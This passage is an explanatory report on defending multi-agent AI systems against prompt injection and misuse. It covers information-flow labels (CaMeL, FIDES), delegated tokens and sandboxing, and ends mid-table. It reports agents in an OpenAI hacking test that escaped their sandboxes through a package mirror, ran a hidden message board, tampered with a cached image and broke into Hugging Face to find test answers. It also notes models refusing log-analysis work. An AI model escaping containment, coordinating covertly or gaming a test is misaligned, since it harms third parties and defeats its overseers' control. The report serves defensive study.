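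When the agent combines values, the result takes the stricter label. Trusted and untrusted text together make untrusted text. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both:

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dan} = {Ben, Carla}

The agent's conversation also has a label. If an untrusted email entered it directly, the whole conversation would become untrusted and the agent could no longer take consequential actions. FIDES therefore hides a tool's result in a variable whenever the result would make the label stricter. The agent can pass the variable to another tool, have a quarantined model process it, or open it, which triggers those restrictions.

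The system then checks each tool call against two basic policies. A consequential action is allowed only if both the decision to take it and its arguments are trusted. A message can be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. Developers can adapt the policies to each tool, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message body.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The basic agent in the table has no variables. The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored.

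| Agent | Policies | Workspace tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Basic | On | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES | Off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES | On | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policies stopped the attacks for both FIDES and the basic agent. With policies on, the variables helped FIDES complete about eight percentage points more tasks on average than the basic agent. The travel tasks were an exception because many travel tools are allowed to run even in an untrusted conversation, so the variables only gave GPT-4o more chances to make mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

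The figures for FIDES and CaMeL aren't comparable, because the models and policies differed. CaMeL is the stricter design, because its planning model never receives tool results. FIDES can handle tasks where the next step depends on a document's contents, but it may then need a person's permission.

### Fewer requests for approval

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that comparisons like these are unfair to the secure designs. Researchers usually count a task as failed if a policy blocks it, and they compare the secure agent with an unprotected one that acts freely, although many real products ask a person to approve every consequential action. A fairer measure is how much an agent can do without asking for approval.

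The PRUDENTIA agent builds on FIDES and shows the planning model the policies so that it can account for them in its plans. The comparison below used OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo.

| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|
| Basic, with approval for every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Basic, with labels and policies | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. This reduces the number of requests, but each one matters more. The evaluation assumes that the user would spot every attack, which is optimistic because people tend to ignore frequent warnings.

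### Carrying labels between agents

In the CaMeL experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, an untrusted summary lost its label at a handoff. Their remedy, Multi-CaMeL, changes what one agent can send to another.

Single-agent CaMeL treats the request as one piece of text, while Multi-CaMeL divides it into a message and a set of named variables. The receiving agent's planning model reads the message but not the variables' contents. It can write a plan that uses a variable, and the software fills in the value when the plan runs. For example, if the coordinator is sending Dora feedback on her website, the message contains only the instruction to send the provided content to the recipient. The feedback, which may include planted text from the site, is passed as a variable.

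The interpreter enforces this division by blocking any message that depends on a tool's output, so the developers don't have to rely on the agents to respect it. It also keeps each variable's labels as the variable moves between agents, so a policy can cover the whole system.

In the Multi-CaMeL paper's tests on MultiAgentDojo, its multi-agent version of AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against Multi-CaMeL. The measured improvement was small because very few attacks had succeeded against single-agent CaMeL. But the attacks came from a benchmark for single agents, and an attacker who knew about the weakness could target the handoffs between agents, a route that Multi-CaMeL removes by design.

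The drop in completed tasks is easier to see on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which a coordinator directs four specialist agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues used 112 of its tasks, leaving out 29 that could not be completed as written.

| Models | Drop from adding CaMeL to each agent | Further drop with Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five | 21.6 points | 3.2 points |
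| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 13.4 points | 0.85 points |

Protecting the handoffs therefore adds little loss for a company that already uses CaMeL, but a company starting from nothing would take on the losses from both CaMeL and the handoff protection. The stronger models lost less, which suggests that the loss will keep shrinking.

Most of the failures came from committing to a plan too early. A plan can include a second attempt in case the first fails, but only if the planning model predicted the failure. Sometimes a specialist couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, and the coordinator continued without detecting the mismatch. In the invoice system, that could mean paying June's invoice instead of July's.

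The same rigidity protects the system from the control-flow hijacking that Triedman and colleagues demonstrated, in which false error reports led a coordinator to choose new steps. A coordinator with a fixed plan can't choose new steps in response to any error report, even a true one.

The guarantee covers systems arranged as a tree, where each agent takes requests from one parent and sends its answers back. It doesn't yet cover agents that message one another freely or share memory, so it doesn't cover the invoice system's notes store. If the reader agent saves an account number there as plain text, the next agent to open the note can't tell that a supplier wrote it. Until someone extends the proof, the company could store labels with the notes or treat every note as untrusted.

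A simpler measure is to restrict which agent may call which, as Jha and colleagues propose in *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*. In the invoice system, the runtime could let only the coordinator call the payments agent, and only after the records agent has answered. This would stop an attack that skips the check or has the reader agent request a payment directly. It wouldn't stop the coordinator from making its usual call with a thief's account number, so the system also needs labels on the data.

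### An account number from a PDF

Suppose accounts staff ask the coordinator to pay a named supplier's latest invoice, for 400 cartons at €16 each. A thief controls the supplier's mailbox, and the PDF contains the thief's account number. With labels in place, the system holds these values:

| Value | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name | The staff's request | Trusted |
| Account number in the PDF | The supplier's email | Untrusted |
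| Account number on file | The supplier database | Trusted |
| Amount in the PDF | The supplier's email | Untrusted |
| Price and quantity ordered | The order database | Trusted |

1. The coordinator's planning model writes the plan before any agent opens the email. The plan is to get the account number and amount from the PDF, look up the account and order on file, compare them, and pay if they match.
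2. The reader extracts the account number. It reaches the coordinator as a variable, still labelled untrusted.
3. The records agent looks up the supplier's account in the database. Only staff can change this record, so the number on file is trusted.
4. The software compares the two numbers. They differ, so the plan alerts the staff and schedules no payment.
5. If the planning model had made a mistake and passed the PDF's number straight to the transfer tool, the policy would have blocked the call, because the recipient's account must be trusted.

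On a legitimate invoice, the account number in the PDF matches the one on file, and the plan pays using the copy from the database. The policy would block the PDF's copy even though it is correct.

The decision to pay still depends on a comparison with untrusted data, so the policy has to make an exception for a yes-or-no (Boolean) answer. FIDES allows for this by labelling values with the kind of information they can carry. A Boolean holds far less information than text and can't contain an instruction. Here an attacker who controls the answer can delay a payment or let one go to the real supplier, but can't redirect it.

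The supplier's name has to come from the staff. If the agent took it from the email, FIDES's rules would label the lookup result as untrusted too, because an untrusted value had determined which record to fetch. Without this rule, an attacker could use an email to make the company pay another supplier in its files.

The policy also needs a rule for the amount, because a payment to the correct account can still be for the wrong amount. The rule could require the payment to equal the order total calculated from the database, which is €6,400.

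Suppliers sometimes change banks, so when the account numbers differ, a member of staff should call the supplier on a phone number already on file and then update the database. Endorsing the PDF would also unblock the payment, but it would turn the thief's account number into trusted data, and every later check would accept it.

Without a trusted record to check a payment against, the system can only block the payment or ask someone. FIDES blocked payments in AgentDojo's banking tasks, where the user often asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Once the agent had opened the file, it could no longer schedule a transaction. Costa and colleagues consider most of these failures intended.

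### Limits of the guarantees

An attacker who can't add a step to an agent's allowed plan may still affect the content of one. If an agent emails a manager a summary of a supplier's message, the supplier can influence what the manager reads. Tallam and Miller point out that the summary could repeat a planted request to forward a file, and the manager might forward it.

Planted data can also determine which branch of a plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, calls this attack "branch steering". For example, a fake button can make the agent take a dangerous branch that was already in the plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes limiting the web requests and tool calls allowed on each branch, and its system blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attack cases in four benchmarks. In the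 invoice system, the equivalent is to set the same limits on account and amount for every branch that ends in a payment.

Multi-CaMeL's perfect score does not cover this problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it without any security policies, so they measured only whether planted text could change the plan. An agent with the same settings could still have sent money to the wrong account through a step that the plan allowed.

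**Bad labels and policies.** The software enforces its policy even if that policy is careless. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write and update the policies, and Tallam and Miller expect large organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules.

Labels can be wrong too. For their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This was a reasonable baseline, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. The zero in their results shows that the policies work when the labels are right. FIDES and CaMeL also trust the tools, so their guarantees don't cover malicious tool descriptions.

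**Open-ended tasks.** A planning model can't plan for "do whatever this email asks" without reading the email. Costa and colleagues found that the right steps depended on the data in 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, about 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks. For tasks like these, where the steps depend on the data, the company can offer a fixed menu of actions, ask a person, or leave the work to staff.

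**Side channels.** An observer may learn a secret from an agent's behaviour without seeing the secret. If an agent contacts an outside website once for each overdue invoice, the site's owner can learn how many invoices are overdue by counting the visits. Errors and delays can also reveal information. CaMeL's strict mode reduces some of these leaks. FIDES guarantees only that secret data doesn't flow directly into a public place, because blocking every indirect leak would forbid too many ordinary tool calls.

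The software that tracks the labels can also have flaws. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of information flow in agents, identifies one in CaMeL's interpreter. A value can keep a trusted label even when an untrusted condition determined it. Each use of the flaw leaks up to one bit, but an attacker can repeat it freely. Multi-CaMeL inherits the flaw because it builds on the same interpreter, so its proof holds for the design but not yet for every program the current software runs.

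## Identity, permissions and delegation between agents

Labels let the software check where data came from. A policy also has to depend on which agent is making a request, whom it is acting for and what each may do. If the payments agent logs in to the bank with a clerk's password, the bank can't tell the agent from the clerk, so it can't set a lower payment limit for the agent.

### Why an agent needs its own identity

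One quick way to connect an agent to a company's systems is to give it a user's full login. The agent can then do everything the user can do, the logs attribute its actions to the user, and nobody can revoke the agent's access without also locking out the user.

The other is a service account, which belongs to a program and is often already shared by several. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, describes a hypothetical team in a hurry that connects a procurement agent through an existing service account with broad permissions. Within two weeks, the agent has approved purchases outside the company's rules, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details while "fixing" data. The finance system approved the change to the bank details automatically. Permission to change those details is the one a thief would most want in the invoice system. Bradshaw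 recommends a named person who answers for the agent, narrow permissions, a stated level of autonomy and records good enough for an investigation.

An agent with its own identity can still act for a user when that is safer. *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026) makes this choice separately for each MCP server. The agent runs one query with a token issued on the employee's behalf, but uses its own identity for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The backend, rather than the agent, sends email after someone approves the message.

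The invoice system could follow the same approach. When a clerk requests a payment, the system should make it on the clerk's behalf, so that the clerk's limit applies. When the reader checks the mailbox overnight, no user has made a request, so it should act under its own identity.

### What the existing standards prove

In OAuth, a user logs in to an authorization server and agrees to give an agent some access. The server issues an access token, and the agent presents it to a service, which checks the issuer, the expiry time and the permitted actions. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. A valid token therefore proves that the server granted the access, but not that the caller is the agent that received it. OAuth extensions can tie a token to a private key, so a stolen copy is useless without the key.

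**Token exchange**, a 2020 extension of OAuth, lets an agent trade a user's token for a new one, usually with narrower permissions. It allows both impersonation, where the new token looks as if the user were acting directly, and delegation, where the new token names both the user and the agent. Delegation suits agents better because a service can apply both parties' limits and record who did what.

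**SPIFFE workload identities.** *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) lists SPIFFE, a framework for giving running programs cryptographic identities, as one way to identify agents. SPIRE is software that implements SPIFFE. It checks properties of a running program, such as the system account it runs under, and issues a short-lived certificate if they match what the operator registered. The program therefore doesn't need a stored password that an attacker could steal. But the certificate identifies a program, so agents that run inside the same process may share one identity.

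A June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires clients to name the server they want a token for, and servers to reject tokens not issued for them. It also forbids servers from passing a client's token on to another service. These rules stop a malicious server from reusing a token elsewhere. However, authorization is optional in MCP, and a server without it gets none of this protection.

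An A2A agent card lists an agent's abilities and the authentication methods it accepts. The publisher can sign the card, which proves who published it and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't prove that the description is true or authorize the agent to do anything. An agent that wants to delegate a task still has to obtain credentials separately.

| Credential | What a valid one establishes | What it leaves open |
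|---|---|---|
| OAuth access token | A server granted this access | Whether the caller is the intended holder |
| Exchanged token naming both parties | This agent may act for this user | Whether the user wanted this particular action |
| SPIFFE certificate | The caller is a registered program | Whose text is influencing the program |
| MCP token check | The token is meant for this server | Whether the tool call is appropriate |
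| Signed A2A card | Who published the description | Whether the agent behaves as described |

None of these credentials proves that an agent's current instruction is legitimate. If a thief uses a PDF to deceive the reader agent, that agent still has a valid certificate. The payments agent then presents a genuine token naming the clerk, who requested a payment to someone other than the thief.

Identity limits what a deceived agent can do and lets investigators trace the request. The data labels in FIDES and CaMeL track where the account number came from, which identity does not show.

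### One payment, three sets of permissions

Suppose a clerk may schedule payments of up to €5,000. The coordinator may only assign work, and the payments agent may pay known suppliers any amount. The clerk asks the system to pay the €6,400 carton invoice.

The payments agent has permission to make this payment, but the clerk doesn't. If the bank tool checks only the agent's permissions, the clerk can get around the €5,000 limit simply by asking the agent, which makes the agent a confused deputy. The safe permission is the intersection, meaning only what every set allows:

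allowed = clerk's rights ∩ what the coordinator may pass on ∩ payments agent's rights ∩ what the task needs

The coordinator's set in the formula contains the rights it may pass on. The coordinator has no right to pay anyone, so if the formula used its own rights, the intersection would be empty and no payment could go through. It can forward the clerk's authority, or a narrower version of it, to the payments agent, but can't use that authority at the bank.

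The intersection of the permissions allows payments of up to €5,000 to known suppliers, so the tool rejects the €6,400 payment. A manager with a higher limit would have to request it.

Now suppose the next invoice is for 200 cartons at €16 each, or €3,200. The permission can become narrower at each step:

| Step | Permission |
|---|---|
| Clerk's own rights | Schedule payments of up to €5,000 |
| Coordinator's token | Assign one payment of up to €3,200 to this supplier within 15 minutes; not valid at the bank |
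| Payments agent's token | Make that payment once, before the same deadline |
| Final check by the bank tool | All of the above, and the account must be on file |

The program that issues the tokens should read the €3,200 figure from the order database. If the coordinator chose the figure, planted text could raise it as high as €5,000, the clerk's limit, which doesn't depend on the coordinator.

An agent can also get around a €5,000 limit on each payment by splitting €6,400 into two payments of €3,200. In the experiments by Triedman and colleagues, coordinators looked for another way to finish a task after an error, and splitting the payment is an obvious thing to try. The limit should therefore cover the whole invoice or the whole day, and the bank tool has to keep a running total.

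A shared key would remove these protections. If all five agents use one key for the mailbox, the database and the bank, the key needs the union of their permissions instead of the intersection. An attacker who takes over the reader's software can then call the bank directly, and the bank can't apply the clerk's limit because the key doesn't identify the clerk. The logs don't show which agent acted. Revoking the key after a suspected theft stops all five agents, so staff may hesitate to do it.

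### Longer chains

Token exchange can record several handoffs. The payments agent's token can name the coordinator as an earlier actor and the clerk as the user. But under the standard, a service must base its decision on the token's main claims and the current actor, and treat earlier actors only as information. A company would need its own rule to refuse payment requests that had passed through another firm's agent.

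Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues at Google proposed in 2014, are tokens whose permissions any holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. They rely on a keyed hash, a function that turns a key and some text into a short code. Nobody can recover the key from the code.

1. The bank tool creates a token with an identifier and computes a code from its secret key: s₀ = H(key, identifier).
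2. The coordinator adds a restriction, such as "at most €3,200", and computes a new code with the old code as the key: s₁ = H(s₀, restriction).
3. It passes on the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but not s₀.
4. The bank tool repeats the calculation with its secret key. If the codes match, it checks that the payment meets every restriction.

The payments agent can add restrictions but can't remove the €3,200 limit, because that would require s₀. This enforces narrowing well, but it doesn't ensure that a deceived coordinator chooses the right restriction. It also works only for conditions that software can check, such as "at most €3,200", and not for conditions like "only if the invoice is genuine".

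*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) takes a less radical approach. It proposes adding two credentials to OAuth and OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth. One identifies the agent, and the other records what a particular user has authorized the agent to do. Adoption would be easier because companies could add these credentials to their existing login systems.

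Existing identity systems may not be ready for the level of detail that agents require. In a March 2026 submission to NIST, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a mismatch between the fine-grained answers agents need from these systems and what organisations have deployed. WorkOS, which sells login software, says problems start when one agent creates a second that calls a third, and tells companies that depend on deep chains of agents to "expect to pioneer".

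### Taking authority back

A company may have to revoke authority in the middle of a task, for example because an attacker has taken over a clerk's account. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but the service accepts a revoked token until it expires. Checking every request with the issuer solves this, but it adds some delay and makes requests fail whenever the issuer is unavailable.

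Delegation makes revocation harder. The token-exchange standard treats each exchange as a one-time event, so revoking the first token doesn't necessarily revoke the tokens that agents obtained with it. If a chain has three tokens that each last 15 minutes, and each agent makes its exchange just before the old token expires, the delegated authority can last almost 45 minutes. If no token may outlive the one it came from, the maximum is 15 minutes.

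Short token lifetimes are therefore the most practical defence so far, but they don't cover every case. An agent at another company may have exchanged the token at that company's own server, and the first company may have no record of the new token. Yang and colleagues point out that systems in which agents join, leave or create new agents have to update trust and revocation while they run. Anyone claiming that such a system is secure also needs to specify how a new agent inherits trust.

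Some effects of an agent's authority remain after its token is revoked. If the payments agent has scheduled a transfer for Friday, revoking its token on Thursday doesn't cancel the transfer. The bank tool could check the clerk's authority again on Friday before making the transfer. A note that the agent saved under the old authority needs separate treatment, because other agents may still act on it.

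### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of its own AI tools. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, summarises the company's report:

1. In September, a fake recruiter got an engineer to download a malicious "assignment" onto a work computer.
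2. On 20 October, the attacker reached an internal AI tool through that computer and used it to compromise the computers of two colleagues on the wallet team.
3. One of those computers held a token for deploying containers, the packages in which much server software runs.
4. On 29 October, the attacker logged on to the other colleague's computer, used the stolen credentials to deploy a container and started the theft.

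Excess privilege is a plausible explanation for the theft, but the published accounts don't establish which permissions the AI tool had, or whether it acted under its own identity or the engineer's. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026), co-CEO Yi He said the company had loosened some permissions during its AI push and would tighten them. InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reports that Yi He linked the theft more directly to overly broad access granted when Binance introduced its AI tools, but only as a possibility.

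Most of the attack also did not require AI. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, mentioned an engineer's laptop and a service container but no AI tool. The security expert in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* points to both fake interviews and security failures in workplace AI.

The accounts are clearer about the deployment token and the slow revocation. The stolen credentials worked from a second engineer's computer. A token tied to a key on the first computer would have been harder to use, although the attackers had compromised both machines. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that suspending withdrawals didn't stop all the transfers. Binance had to build new procedures to revoke the authorisations, and the last theft came nearly four hours after the first.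 Having these procedures ready might have prevented the later losses, but probably not the first ones, since the attackers emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes.

### Approval by a person

When a manager approves the €6,400 payment, the agents gain a permission that the clerk couldn't give them. Approval is therefore a form of authorization and, like a good token, should cover one action, expire soon and come from someone with the right to grant it.

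The approver needs to see the supplier, the amount and the full account number, and the source of each. The screen should also show who made the request, which agents handled it and whether anything differs from the company's records. "Account number taken from an email; differs from the one on file" is more useful than "Pay supplier?". The software should take these details from the pending tool call and the database, because a summary written by the model may repeat false details planted by an attacker.

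The approval should then apply only to the values on the screen. Since 2019, European Union rules have required banks to tie a customer's approval of an online payment to its amount and payee. If either changes, the approval code stops working. The same check works for agents without modification because it doesn't involve a model.

An approval screen is also the wrong place to collect passwords. MCP's elicitation feature lets a server ask the user for information. Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI* points out that this could bring secrets into the agent's conversation, and that the MCP specification warns against using elicitation for sensitive material.

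The best measurements of how people respond to frequent warnings come from older software. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded more than 25 million browser security warnings. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, and Firefox users about 33%. For malware and phishing warnings, the rates ranged from 7% to 23%. People evidently don't ignore every warning, and the wide range suggests that design matters. The comparison between browsers is imperfect because their users differed and Firefox could store a user's earlier decision.

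Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. Fatigue could explain this rate, but careful users would also approve 93% of requests if that share were harmless. To distinguish between the two, a company could add a few fake malicious requests that the software can't execute and count how many the approvers reject.

The easiest remedy is to ask for approval less often. An accounts department that handles 100 invoices a day, with eight tool calls each, would face 800 requests a day if every call needed approval. If the system asked only about new account numbers and amounts over the clerk's limit, there might be five. Captain Compliance similarly advises keeping human approval for rare steps with a large impact. But this works only if software enforces the limits on all the other steps.

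### What NIST has done

In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues propose a project to demonstrate, with commercially available technology, how existing identity standards apply to agents. The draft consists mainly of questions, including how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to link an agent's identity to that of the person who approves its work. WorkOS credits NIST with identifying long chains of agents as an open problem, but the only delegation the paper covers is delegation "on behalf of" someone.

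When an agent combines data from several sources, FIDES would let only people who may read every source read the result. That is a sensible minimum, but a combination can be more sensitive than its parts. For example, a clerk who may open any single invoice shouldn't necessarily receive a table of every supplier's prices.

The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST followed the paper with two blog posts. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued for a strong identity foundation. According to Captain Compliance's commentary, the post's closing advice is to check current identity systems against current standards, because agents will make existing gaps worse. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) discussed principles for the systems that manage agents' identities.

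The planned result is a practice guide with worked implementations. The concept paper limits the first phase to agents inside an organisation, where the owner can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. It excludes external agents from untrusted sources. The invoice company could use such a guide for its own five agents, but would need other rules before letting a supplier's agent request payments through A2A.

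## Isolating code execution and network access

Permissions and data labels control an agent's tool calls, but they control much less when the tool runs code. If the analyst in the invoice system runs a Python program, the runtime processes only one tool call, even though the program can then open files, start other programs and contact outside addresses. The company therefore has to limit what the program can reach, whatever the program does.

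### From text to a running program

Once the runtime has passed the model's program to the code runner, three things happen:

1. The code runner starts the program under some account on some computer, known as the host.
2. The program inherits what that account has: its files, its network connection, and often passwords or tokens that somebody stored there for convenience.
3. The program makes system calls, for example to open a file or connect to an address.

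A person or a second model can inspect a program before it runs, but a few harmless-looking lines may install a package that runs its own code. Limits on system calls are more dependable because a program normally needs a system call to open a file or a network connection.

### What the code shares with the host

Isolation methods differ mainly in how much of the host the code can access. Process limits let the program run directly on the host but restrict which files it can open, which system calls it can make and how much memory it can use. A container gives the program its own view of the files, processes and network, but all containers on a host share the same kernel.

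Google's gVisor runs a program between untrusted code and the host kernel. This program intercepts system calls and handles most of them itself, so the untrusted code rarely interacts with the host kernel. A small virtual machine, such as one run by Amazon's Firecracker, has its own kernel and shares only the hardware and a thin layer of virtualization software with the host.

| Method | What the code shares with the host | What an escape usually takes | Main cost |
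|---|---|---|---|
| Process limits | The kernel, plus any files and connections the rules leave open | A gap in the rules or a flaw in the kernel | Very little |
| Container | The kernel | A flaw in the kernel, or a careless setting that exposes the host's files | Little |
| Intercepted system calls | A small part of the kernel | A flaw in the intercepting program, and often another in the kernel | Slower file and network use; some programs don't work |
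| Small virtual machine | The hardware and the software that runs the machine | A flaw in that software or in the hardware | Some memory and a short start-up time |

A container is a fairly weak boundary for code that may be hostile, because it shares the host's kernel, and kernels are large and researchers keep finding flaws in them. A small virtual machine is the better default for an agent that reads untrusted text and then writes programs. Firecracker can start one in about 125 milliseconds, so startup time is rarely a good reason to avoid it.

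None of these methods restricts where the code can send data. Even a program in a perfectly isolated virtual machine can send every contract in its folder to an attacker if it has an open network connection.

### Files, credentials and outgoing traffic

The sandbox that Anthropic published for Claude Code in October 2025 uses process limits built into Linux and macOS, which also apply to any program that the agent's commands start.

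- **Files:** The agent can change files in the project's folder but not elsewhere. By default it could still read most of the computer, so owners had to block the folders that held their keys.
- **Outgoing traffic:** The sandbox has no direct network connection. Requests go to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes them on only if the user has approved the destination's domain.
- **Credentials:** In the version that runs on Anthropic's servers, the key to the user's code repository never enters the sandbox. The agent holds a limited credential for a second proxy. That proxy checks the request, for example that it changes only the permitted branch of the code, and then adds the real key.

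Anthropic argued that the file and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, a deceived agent could send the user's keys to an attacker, and without file limits, it could gain network access by altering something that a program outside the sandbox trusts. Anthropic also reported that the sandbox cut permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use.

The protection the proxy provides depends on its list of domains. GitHub, for example, hosts content from anyone, so a program allowed to contact it could upload private files to a stranger's repository. The invoice system's analyst doesn't need a network to multiply 400 by 16, so the company can avoid this risk by loading the figures and Python packages into the sandbox beforehand and giving it no network connection.

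### Mirrors, caches and shared storage

Most coding agents need more network access than the analyst does, and companies often give them a package mirror, an internal service that supplies software packages so the sandbox doesn't have to contact the internet. The mirror is a trust boundary for three reasons, though it looks like ordinary infrastructure.

A mirror that fetches packages on request has network access that the sandbox lacks. If a sandboxed program can influence which address the mirror contacts, it can use that access, which makes the mirror a confused deputy. A cache serves one program's download to later programs that request it, so anyone who can change the stored copy can change what those programs run. Any storage that two sandboxes can both read and write lets them pass data to each other, however well each is otherwise isolated.

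The safest mirror holds a fixed set of packages fetched and checked in advance, accepts no writes from the sandbox and has no route to the internet. This is inconvenient when an agent needs an unusual package, and OpenAI chose a more flexible arrangement.

### A hacking test at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test they were taking. Nobody had planted instructions or asked them to attack the company.

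The test was ExploitGym, in which agents must turn reported software vulnerabilities into working attacks. University researchers and the Max Planck Institute built its 898 tasks from real flaws in popular software, including the Linux kernel, according to *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026).

According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, an internal research model trained for persistence and for working with other agents did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Both ran without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in OpenAI's products, the products' system prompts, or the reviewer model that checks risky tool calls. This made sense for a test of maximum capability, but it left the isolation as the only safeguard against harm.

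Some of the tasks may have been impossible. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI also found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and join the board.

### How separate agents met

Each test run had its own container, with separate controls on its network access. The runs still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal installation of Artifactory, JFrog's package service. Artifactory could reach the internet, and many runs logged in to it with the same credential.

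The message board began during training. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents came across such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given them all read and write access to the service, so they didn't have to exploit any flaw.

The agents did need a flaw to reach the internet. By 26 May, they had got Artifactory to contact outside addresses for them, and a month later they had administrator control of it. Their traffic took the service down on 4 July. OpenAI then rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable parts and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service. Later that day they started a new message board, which stored messages in folder names instead of file contents.

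On 9 July, an agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent got out through Artifactory, a route those controls didn't cover.

Agents also replaced a trusted program image in Artifactory's cache with their own version. A later run of OpenAI's test that requested the trusted image could have started the agents' version instead, but OpenAI found no evidence that any run did.

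Estimates of the number of agents vary. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the incident for Redwood Research alongside the evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) refers to thousands of agents and more than 70,000 messages. OpenAI's report gives no total, so the investigators' count is the better estimate.

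### What they reached at Hugging Face

The agents attacked Hugging Face through a test application they had taken over, rather than directly from OpenAI's network. A customer of the cloud company Modal had left the application open to anyone. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, notes that Modal's own platform was not compromised, but the agents got into four accounts on four outside services. They also found Hugging Face users' access tokens on the public internet, including 14 in a single public dataset.

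The main boundary that failed at Hugging Face was between data and code. Its servers process datasets that users upload. On 11 July, agents uploaded datasets that made a server first disclose its files and credentials, and later run the agents' commands. According to OpenAI, the agents went from a single worker (a program that processes datasets) to administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

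By 13 July, the agents had run code on 41 of these workers, taken full control of at least one machine, collected production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had accessed customer content in only five datasets, all apparently connected to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

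Narrow permissions helped where they existed. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained a machine's temporary credentials but could read little with them beyond that machine's own details, and Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for stored secrets. Elsewhere, a token from a compromised worker gave access to the secret of a tool that managed access to the clusters, which made it possible to inventory an entire cluster.

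*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The timeline starts two days before OpenAI's date for the first compromise of Hugging Face's production systems because it includes the agents' work on the outside base. The count covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, so the true number may be higher.

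### How each side noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion from a combination of signals, using software that sorts security alerts with a language model. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. The agents had spread through its clusters over a weekend, and one of its fixes ensures that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

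Its staff first used commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house.

OpenAI had more chances to notice, and earlier ones:

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
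| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The report mentions no response |
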